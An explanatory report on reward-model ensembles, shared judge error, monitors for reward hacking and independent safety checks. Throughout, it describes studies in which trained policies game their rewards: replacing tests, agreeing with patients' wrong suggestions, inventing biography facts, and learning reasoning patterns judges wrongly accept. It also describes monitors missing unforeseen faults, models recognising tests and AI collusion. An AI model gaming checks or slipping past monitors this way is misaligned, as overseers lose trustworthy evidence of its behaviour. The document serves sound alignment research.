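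Training a policy optimizes the reward more strongly than picking from a fixed set of answers does. The table shows the evaluator's average score for policies trained with the smallest reward models to give helpful replies. A lower penalty for drifting from the starting model allows stronger optimization.

| Drift penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
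| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble's score was the last to fall. With the two larger reward model sizes, it did not fall at any penalty the researchers tried.

The evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was checking, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but revealed more reward hacking in the trained policies than the first evaluator had.

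### Hacks that every member rewarded

Pretrain ensembles did not prevent some reward hacks. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data contained a list, and lists were equally common in the replies people preferred and those they rejected. After training with the ensemble, or with any one of three of the five reward models alone, about half of the replies contained a list. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

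People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policies took both far beyond anything in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give different scores to borderline cases like those in their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same way to answers that look very different. Training moves the policy towards such answers, where differences between the scores no longer help to detect mistakes.

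### What different base models change

Later work helps explain why pretraining matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored versions of "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models and found that it was hard to remove with more preference data.

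An ensemble of only Llama-based models would share their leaning towards freedom. Adding Gemma-based models would partly offset it. Eisenstein's ensemble used five pretrained models with the same design and training text, so an ensemble that mixes model families may remove errors that one could not.

Other biases occur in reward models from several families. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, built on DeBERTa, Qwen and Llama, by comparing their scores for wrong answers with and without an expression of uncertainty. A good reward model would prefer a wrong answer that admits doubt to one that doesn't. On multiple-choice arithmetic, one model did so 27% of the time and the other four less than 6% of the time, so an average of the five would still favour confident mistakes. Adjusting each model removed most of the bias, but the researchers first had to know which bias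 to look for.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a mixed ensemble in training. Four language models from different families judged whether a policy's answers to school arithmetic problems were correct, and the reward was the average strength of their "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

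In separate runs, the researchers gave a single judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had 10% of the answers and declined only slightly when it had 1%. Giving one judge a few correct answers therefore did more to prevent reward hacking than adding three extra judges.

### Shared error and individual error

The split that Afrin and Shihab make between shared and individual error applies to reward models as well as language-model judges. In its simplest version, judge j gives an answer the score

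score = q + c + uⱼ.

Here q is the answer's true quality, c is the error all judges share on that answer, and uⱼ is judge j's individual error. A judge may also score every answer to a prompt too high, but that does not affect which answer wins. We assume that the shared and individual errors are independent and average zero over the possible answers to a prompt.

With J judges, the mean score is q + c plus the average of the individual errors, so

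Variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error appears in every score and also in the mean, so it cancels:

Expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Two invented ensembles of three judges show how misleading disagreement can be.

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
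|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar judges | 0.2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Similar judges | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The similar judges disagree a tenth as much, but their mean is less reliable. A developer who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would trust the wrong ensemble.

Experiments have also found disagreement between reward models to be a poor guide for choosing training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) asked for more human labels on the cases where their ensemble disagreed most. This brought no significant improvement, probably because disagreement was only weakly related to error. Afrin and Shihab chose training prompts by disagreement and scored 0.023 higher than with random prompts. But they had only three pairs of training runs, and the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

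### Why scores alone cannot reveal the shared error

Suppose three judges score two answers, and consider two possibilities for the answers' true quality.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Quality if there is no shared error | Quality if there is shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Answer B | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The same scores can arise in two ways. In the first, the judges make only small individual mistakes, and B is better. For example, judge 1 gives A a 5 when its true quality is 6. In the second, the judges make the same individual mistakes, but all three also underrate A by 2 and overrate B by 2. A's true quality is then 8, so judge 1 still gives it 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, but A is now the better answer. Because the scores are identical, ranking by the mean, the minimum or the mean less a penalty puts B first in both cases.

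The general proof works in the same way. Take any set of numbers h, one for each answer. Add h to the answer's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + (error − h) = q + error.

Every score stays the same, and so does anything a developer can calculate from the scores, including their correlations and disagreement. Adding more judges doesn't help, because h can be subtracted from their errors too. The only restriction is that h must average zero over the possible answers, as +2 and −2 do in the example, so that the errors still average zero.

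A developer therefore needs either outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes such assumptions, treating true quality and shared influences, such as a preference for longer answers, as separate hidden factors that it estimates from the pattern of scores. In its own tests, with 11 to 20 judges, it was more accurate than simple averaging. But if its assumptions are wrong for a particular ensemble, the scores may not show it.

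### How far the winning answer can be overrated

Suppose a policy writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the winner is overrated by at most

√(2v · ln K).

The chance that the judges overrate a particular answer by more than t is at most e^(−t²/2v). The chance that they overrate at least one of K answers by that much is at most K times that bound. The new bound falls below 1 once t exceeds √(2v · ln K), and larger errors quickly become unlikely. The winner can't be more overrated than the most overrated candidate, and a slightly longer calculation shows that the winner is overrated by at most √(2v · ln K) on average.

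With v = 1, the limit is 1.18 points for 2 answers, 2.63 for 32 and 3.72 for 1,024, and it keeps growing slowly as the number of answers increases. Adding judges lowers the limit, but not below the level set by Var(c). If Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 3, three judges give v = 2 and a limit of 3.72 for 32 answers. With an unlimited number of judges, v falls to 1 and the limit to 2.63.

Choosing the winner instead of the truly best candidate loses, on average, at most twice this limit in quality. The winner scored at least as high as the best candidate, so the difference between their errors must be at least as large as the difference in their quality. The difference between their errors can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

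These are upper limits, and actual overrating may be much lower. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and K, overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit. The simulations used bell-shaped errors, so they tested the mathematics but not whether real judges meet the assumption.

The result applies only while the errors keep the same distribution, and Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can change it.

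### Two outside measurements

To estimate v, a developer needs to know the answers' true quality. Researchers often use a stronger judge as a stand-in, but it makes errors too. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean on an answer and η₁ (eta) the stand-in's error. Subtracting the stand-in's score from the mean leaves e − η₁. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of this difference is v + Var(η₁), which overestimates v. The stand-in's error enters every judge's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like an error the judges share.

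A second stand-in, with error η₂, solves this problem. The developer multiplies the two differences and averages the result over many answers:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the three errors are unrelated and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, leaving only v. The shared part is then v minus Var(u)/J, and the developer can calculate Var(u)/J from the disagreement. In a simulation where v was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy stand-in and 0.623 with two.

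The stand-ins' errors must be unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. Suppose both stand-ins share the ensemble's error c. Subtracting their scores from the ensemble's removes c from both differences, so the product of the differences averages only Var(u)/J, and the estimate of the shared part is zero. For example, if the ensemble and both stand-ins overrate lists, the ensemble would appear to have no shared error.

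Afrin and Shihab recommend outside measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge. If the exact check makes no errors, it is enough by itself.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a Llama-based reward model as a stand-in for true quality. An ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The real figure may be higher, because the stand-in's errors make the tested models look more alike than they are.

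With 32 answers to choose from, a single DeBERTa model overrated the answer it chose by 1.19 points for one policy and 1.27 for another. The ensemble of four overrated its choice by 0.80 and 0.69. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. This test compared only one model with one group of four, so some of the difference may come from which models were in the group.

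They also tried a second stand-in, built on Mistral. On arithmetic problems, its scores correlated with those of the Llama-based one at 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, which means the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts, and there was no exact check to show which.

Another test covered every combination of the five reward models, using arithmetic problems with known answers. A very small language model, right only 3% of the time, wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. A perfect judge could have found a right answer for 44 of the problems.

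| Rule for choosing the answer | Right answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, picked beforehand | 9 |
| *CARE* | 11 |
| Mean of all five | 12 |
| Minimum, disagreement penalty or weights based on error covariance | 13 each |

These differences are too small to show that any rule was better than the mean. Using all five models raised the share of right answers by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overrating. But every rule chose a wrong answer on more than two thirds of the problems that had a right answer among the candidates.

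Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance without assuming a bell curve. From 80 pairs of answers, they typically estimated a variance of about 0.017, but the guarantee required them to add 0.61 for sampling error. The resulting limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### When more reward models do lead to the right answer

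Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) prove a result that seems at first to contradict this analysis. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, they consider n reward models produced independently by the same training process. Let r̄ be the average score over all the reward models that the process could produce. As n grows, the difference in performance between a policy trained on the ensemble's mean and one trained on r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble therefore leads to the right result.

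The two analyses differ in one assumption. The ensemble reaches the right result only if the reward models are unbiased, meaning their errors on each answer average to zero. In Afrin and Shihab's notation, c must be zero for every answer. If it isn't, the Apple proof leads to the same conclusion as theirs, that the ensemble converges on a policy trained with the shared bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the hacks that Eisenstein's team found as an example.

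If a training process tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, each independent run will probably produce another model that overrates them. Averaging more of these models reduces the random variation in the ensemble's mean but does not remove the shared bias toward lists.

The same paper's formula for ideal training matches the one in Shapira and colleagues' model of flattery, with β equal to 1/λ, where λ is the drift penalty. Under this formula, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its probability before rescaling by an extra factor of about 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 55 when λ = 0.25. If the whole ensemble overrates the answer by 1 point, adding more models with the same bias does not change these factors.

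Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally, and they acknowledge that unbiased reward models may be hard to build. One difficulty is that preference data usually records which of two answers people preferred, but not by how much. A reward model can fit such data perfectly and still be far off about the size of the difference. The comparisons would not correct this error in the other members of the ensemble either.

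## Monitors built from the failures their designers expected

Reward models learn from general preferences between answers, but a monitor looks for a particular kind of misbehaviour, so its designers have to decide in advance what that misbehaviour looks like. If the policy develops a fault they did not foresee, the monitor may miss it for the same reason the reward did.

### How designers build and test a monitor

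Some monitors are language-model judges given a written description of the task and the misbehaviour. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Designers train a probe on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and the designers choose a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. They usually set the threshold on validation data so that only a small share of harmless answers, often 5%, exceeds it. They then report the monitor's accuracy on similar data.

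Suppose a monitor scores answers from 0 to 100. Its designer collects 1,000 harmless answers and 1,000 examples of the failure she expects. She sets the threshold at 70, because only 50 of the harmless answers score higher. The monitor catches 900 of the failures at this threshold, so it is 92.5% accurate. The policy then learns a different fault, and only 8% of the answers with this fault score above 70. If 800 of the next 1,000 bad answers have the new fault and the other 200 have the expected one, the monitor catches 64 + 180 = 244 of them, or 24%, even though repeating the original validation test would still give 92.5%.

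That figure also depends on how common the designer assumed failures to be. If only 1% of real answers are bad, and all of those have the expected fault, the monitor will raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones per 100,000 answers. Only 15% of its alarms are then correct, even though it catches bad answers and wrongly flags good ones at the rates the designer expected.

Examples of a failure can be misleading even when they are labeled correctly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies that researchers had instructed a model to tell. At the threshold in use, however, it flagged only 9% of the lies that a model with 8 billion parameters told without being asked, and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector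 is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

Designers also have to decide what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor may have many chances to raise a false alarm during one agent task. If each of ten harmless steps has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

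### Why a threshold may not carry over

A monitor's threshold depends on the harmless data its designers used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) notes that tidy collections of instructions can differ greatly from what real users type, so the false-alarm rate can change as soon as the monitor goes into use.

Gao tested monitors on an agent that reads tool results containing planted instructions. One monitor had a 92% chance of scoring a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The 92% figure averages over all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, and a few harmless cases with very high scores can push that threshold above the scores of nearly all the unsafe cases. Other thresholds, meant to give 10% false alarms, produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao had planned on at least 40 unsafe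 cases, so treats this test as too small to be conclusive.

Setting a reliable threshold takes more harmless cases than designers may expect. The strictest choice is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. That threshold is too low if all m cases happen to fall in the bottom 95% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95^m. To keep this risk to 5%, the designer needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

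or 59 cases. For a 10% false-alarm rate the number is 29, and in another of Gao's tests only 23 were available.

Designers can recheck a monitor's threshold after the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that remeasuring false alarms on trusted harmless prompts revealed most of the damaging updates. But because this recheck uses only harmless prompts, it can't show whether the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

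### Three environments that reward the wrong behaviour

Developers can also use a monitor during training to discourage the behaviour it detects. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

| Environment | What the reward was meant to encourage | Reward hack |
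|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes the tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreement with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Detailed, correct and well-written text | Adding invented facts |

The researchers ran each setup ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. When a monitor flagged an answer, the policy usually lost reward. The main monitors were a probe trained on data from outside the environment and a much larger Qwen model as a judge. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general and explained how the task was graded, but did not mention the loophole.

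The probe used in the programming environment had learned from examples of deception and similar behaviour. On programming answers, a threshold the researchers meant to give 5% false alarms gave 9.6% and caught 51% of the hacks. A threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 39.7%.

Most of the programming runs still ended in reward hacking with either monitor. To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, the researchers simulated others by taking the correct labels and reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of them at random. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved what the policy learned about programming at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Before training, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge was 86% accurate.

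### Why random errors do less harm

If a monitor's errors are random, the policy can't lower its chance of a penalty by changing how its hacks look. If they are systematic, the hacks it usually misses get more reward than others, and training makes them more common. Under Egashira and colleagues' definitions, a checker's error rates stay constant during training if its errors are random, but can change if they are systematic.

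Accuracy alone doesn't establish that this explains Wong and colleagues' result, because the monitors also differed in how many hacks they caught. Their reward allows a closer comparison. A successful hack earned 3.5 points. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55. A flagged answer lost 3 points. If the monitor flags a share c of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, hacking pays more than honesty by

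(3.5 − 3c) − (1.55 − 3f) = 1.95 − 3(c − f).

Wong and colleagues did this calculation for the 90% simulated monitor. The results below come from the same calculation for the others, using their error rates from before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged (c) | Honest attempts flagged (f) | Advantage of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −0.45 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.75 |
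| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.71 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.04 |

Hacking gains almost the same reward under the probe as under the 70% simulated monitor. The probe's accuracy is higher only because its test data contained more honest answers than hacks, so we don't need systematic errors to explain why it did no better than the simulated monitor.

The judge is stronger evidence. If its error rates had stayed the same, hacking would have earned barely more reward than honesty, and the judge should have done clearly better than the 70% simulated monitor, but it did not. Its accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs where the researchers compared it with other judges. Three judges that were not used in those runs also became less accurate on the same answers, by 30% to 34%. The estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that the judges shared some weaknesses.

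The judges' accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which one to use. GLM 5.1 scored 85.2% on the test data and the Qwen judge scored 85.7%. The policy solved 19.4% of new programming problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% after training with the Qwen judge.

Random errors can still do damage. Gupta and Joshi explain that such errors scale the useful part of a reward by the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so reversing 40% of verdicts leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of it. In work they survey by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model trained with verdicts reversed on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. No real monitor has purely random errors, so simulated monitors with such errors serve as a comparison, not as a usable design.

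### Monitors built from failures already seen

Designers can also wait for a failure and then build a monitor from it. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three unmonitored programming runs in which the policy had learned to hack. On held-out answers, the probe was 93.5% accurate and caught 92% of hacks.

They then repeated the same three runs with the probe in place. None ended in reward hacking, and the probe's scores did not fall. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but there the policies' internal states changed in a way that lowered its scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was about as large as the one for the original probe, which was trained on unrelated data.

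The new runs had the same task and loophole, and differed mainly in the order of the problems. Even so, the probe became less reliable, though this had not yet let hacking take over. There were only three repeated runs, and developers of large models could rarely afford to train a model twice, first to build the monitor and then to use it.

In the biography environment, the probe had learned from a public collection of invented claims. It caught 68% of hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those that appeared in training. At the threshold that caught 68%, it also flagged 32% of honest biographies. If that false-positive rate held during training, the probe was no better than chance at catching the new hacks.

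### A code judge tuned on fifteen directories

Adjusting a judge's instructions can also fit it to a small sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions until its ratings matched those of senior engineers on 80% of 15 code directories. With the rewritten instructions, the judge matched the reference ratings on 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories.

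The full set of 54 cases includes the original 15. The judge matched 12 of the original 15 (80%) and 28 of all 54 (52%), so it matched about 16 of the other 39 (41%). Part of the difference may be luck, since with only 15 cases the 95% interval around 80% runs from about 55% to 93%. The 80% is also too optimistic because the instructions were chosen for doing well on those 15 cases.

The source of the labels also changed. People had rated only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate those ratings had labelled the other 39. The 51.9% is therefore not a pure measure of agreement with people, and some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the model's labels.

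Wahi's attempts to improve the judge illustrate the limits of writing rules for known failures. The judge had been too generous to code that leaked memory, so Wahi added rules that capped its score. With a rule for one kind of leak, the judge matched 25 of the 54 reference ratings, the same as with the original instructions. After a rule for another kind, it matched 23. Asking the judge to explain its reasons before scoring, with no change to the criteria, raised the number to 28. These are single runs, and a difference of one or two directories means little.

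### A better robot that was harder to monitor

A monitor can become less sensitive even if its verdicts don't influence training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, used the view from a low front camera to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Training used only the simulator's record of success.

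The most informative failure was a hover, in which the robot still held the cube above the tray floor. The researchers compared attempts made without training with those made during training across 20 seeds.

| | Without training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers with the cube below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |
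| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover that the judge accepted | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The robot made far fewer unnoticed mistakes, but the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining hovers. From the front, the rim can hide the gap under a low cube. Without training, the judge accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. During training, 52% of hovers were below the rim. At the same two acceptance rates, the judge would have accepted about 0.52 × 0.86 + 0.48 × 0.06 = 48% of hovers during training, so the change in the mix of heights accounts for nearly all of the increase.

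The designers had tested the judge beforehand on hovers in which the robot aimed to hold the cube 3 or 5 centimetres above the tray floor, higher than the 2-centimetre rim. The judge accepted none of these, so the designers recorded no blind spot for this camera and task. In a later test that included lower hovers, the judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. Both tests included "hovers", but the word covered cases that looked quite different on camera.

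This result comes from one simulated task with one judge and one camera, and only 175 hovers remained during training. The training method may also have contributed. When the researchers updated the robot's settings using all attempts, successful or not, the share of hovers the judge accepted rose to 41.4%. The robot used the same height settings whether or not it let go of the cube, so learning to place it lower may also have lowered the hovers. A different kind of controller might not have this problem.

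### What a pass can show

People who build monitors for known failures can reply that these failures keep happening and are worth catching. Guan and colleagues' judge still flagged half of the remaining hovers. Gao found that probes considerably improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of four settings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes are a useful addition to other classifiers for detecting attempts to use Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, although changes in the data remain difficult for both.

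Better design also reduced hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiments. With a lower threshold, easier training problems and a stronger judge, hacking in the biography environment was 86 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training. In the medical environment, similar changes reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. But the researchers knew which hack to expect, and they used examples of it to choose the final thresholds for the medical and biography probes.

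These monitors are useful, but passing one is not good evidence that an answer is free of other faults. The monitor in the earlier example flags 90% of answers with the expected fault, 8% of those with the new kind and 5% of harmless answers. Suppose 10% of answers have the expected fault, 10% have the new one and 80% are harmless. The monitor then passes 86.2% of all answers. Among those that pass, the share with the expected fault falls from 10% to 1.2%, while the share with the new one rises slightly, from 10% to 10.7%.

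As with a language-model judge, the pass rate can rise without any improvement. If training replaces all the expected failures with the new kind, the pass rate rises to 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 94.4%.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a limit like the one on reward-model ensembles. It applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the training checker's verdicts. Those verdicts, and so the training records, are the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that reads only the records therefore raises alarms equally often in both cases. Labelled examples of failures give a monitor more information, but using them to detect an unfamiliar fault means assuming that the fault resembles the examples. Moya and colleagues show that true labels for a sample of accepted answers can help reduce such errors.

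Developers can also search for failures without naming them first. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then work out whether the chatbot had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate the company's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT wrote code without asking what the user meant, and the user lost data because the code deleted whole spreadsheet rows. The search still depends on the expectation that bad behaviour upsets people, so it could easily miss a fault that users enjoy, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

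## Arguments for independent checks, and what independence costs

A developer who wants a check independent of the reward has to decide how the two should differ. A new judge, a new rubric and an outside review each remove a different shared assumption but leave others in place.

### Six kinds of independence

| What differs from the reward | Example | Assumption no longer shared | What the two may still share |
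|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A reward model trained on new raters' preferences | That the first raters' habits reflect quality | The pretrained model, and habits common to most people |
| Model | A judge from another family | That the training judge reads answers correctly | The rubric, and mistakes common to language models |
| Specification | A rubric that other people write from scratch | That the first rubric covers everything important | The judge that applies both rubrics |
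| Mechanism | Running a program instead of asking a judge to read it | That an answer which looks right is right | The specification, if the tests omit the same cases |
| Use | A check whose verdicts never affect training or selection | That the policy hasn't learned to satisfy this check | Any fault the check and the reward had from the start |
| Institution | An outside evaluator | That people who want to release a model can judge it fairly | The company's data, tests and records |

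Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot with a rubric that doesn't mention drug interactions. An outside laboratory that uses the same rubric will pass answers that recommend a dangerous combination. If a pharmacist writes a new rubric, even the company's original judge may catch the fault.

Changing how a check works can help even if the model stays the same. Zhou found this by making a judge solve each problem before grading it. But even an exact test can't find a fault that appears only in cases it leaves out. If neither the reward nor the tests include a list with repeated numbers, a sorting program that deletes repeats will pass both.

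Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of several AI agents, recommends combining human review, rule-based checks, and judges whose training differs meaningfully. It also suggests treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

### Two lines of evidence that rest on one assumption

Engineers who approve a safety-critical system usually have several lines of evidence, such as test results and a mathematical analysis. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment*, propose expressing doubt about the evidence and its assumptions as a probability. Suppose an engineer believes that a system fails on at most a share y of demands, but allows a chance x that this belief is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong belief means that the system always fails, so the chance of failure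 on the next demand is

x + (1 − x)·y.

If an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the chance that it fails on a given demand could be as high as about 1 in 99. Nearly all of that risk comes from doubt about the evidence, so showing an even lower failure rate would hardly reduce it.

How much a second line of evidence helps depends on whether it shares the first line's assumptions. Suppose a developer has two sets of safety tests, and both assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The developer is 90% sure of this. Even if it is true, each set has a 5% chance of being misleading for reasons of its own. The chance that the developer has no sound evidence is then:

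- with one set of tests, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%
- with both sets, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 10.2%
- with two sets that rest on separate, independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, 0.145² = 2.1%.

The figure would stay above 10% no matter how many more tests the developer ran with the shared assumption. The developer would gain more from checking the assumption, for example by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use.

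Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this kind. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment (harmful aims their developers did not intend). Its evidence is experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the alignment tests are weaker evidence, and so is the experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

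In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright calculated how much a second line of evidence adds in an idealised example. The second line cut doubt to a third of its original level with plausible numbers, but with other numbers, a second line that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it.

A very good result can cast doubt on the checker. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a judge accepts everything. The judge then accepts all 50 answers to a set of hard questions, where even a good model should be right only 90% of the time. A working judge that accepts only right answers would accept all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance that the judge accepts everything therefore rises from 2% to about 80%, and the developer should also trust its earlier verdicts less.

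### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

The 1986 experiment showed why engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two programs. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe a case where a similar multiplication is valid. They pair a complex system, A, with a system, B, simple enough to have a realistic chance of containing no faults. Either system can bring the plant or vehicle to a safe state.

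Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B contains any fault. If B has no faults, the pair never fails. If B has a fault, the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. So

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Two ordinary programs tend to fail together on hard inputs. We can avoid this problem by estimating the chance that the second program, B, contains any fault, instead of how often it fails. A hard input makes the first program, A, more likely to fail, but it can't affect whether B contains a fault, because that was settled when engineers built B. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

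The engineers may still be wrong about both numbers for the same reason, such as a mistake in the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a third number, C, the chance of a shared mistake so serious that they treat both systems as certain to fail. The limit becomes C + (1 − C)·p_A·p_B. If C is 1 in 10,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Most of the new limit comes from the chance of a shared mistake.

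The argument gives AI developers a reason to put a small exact checker beside a language-model judge where the task permits it. A short program can recompute a sum, for example, but nobody knows how to write one that determines whether medical advice is sensible. If the policy learns to fool the judge every time, p_A rises to 1, but the chance that a bad answer passes both checks is still at most p_B. Carey's proposed shutdown module relies on similar reasoning.

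A simple system with the power to override a complex one can also override it when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to these unnecessary interventions, which matter in an aircraft because shutting down a system in flight may be dangerous.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires estimates that AI researchers mostly don't have. Dung and Mai instead asked which conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They first released the analysis in 2025 and published it in a conference proceedings in July 2026.

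The seven conditions are:

- developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models start to feign good behaviour early in training
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
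- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Trains on people's ratings | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Trains on a model's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Trains a strong model on a weaker one's labels | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
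| Representation engineering | Alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

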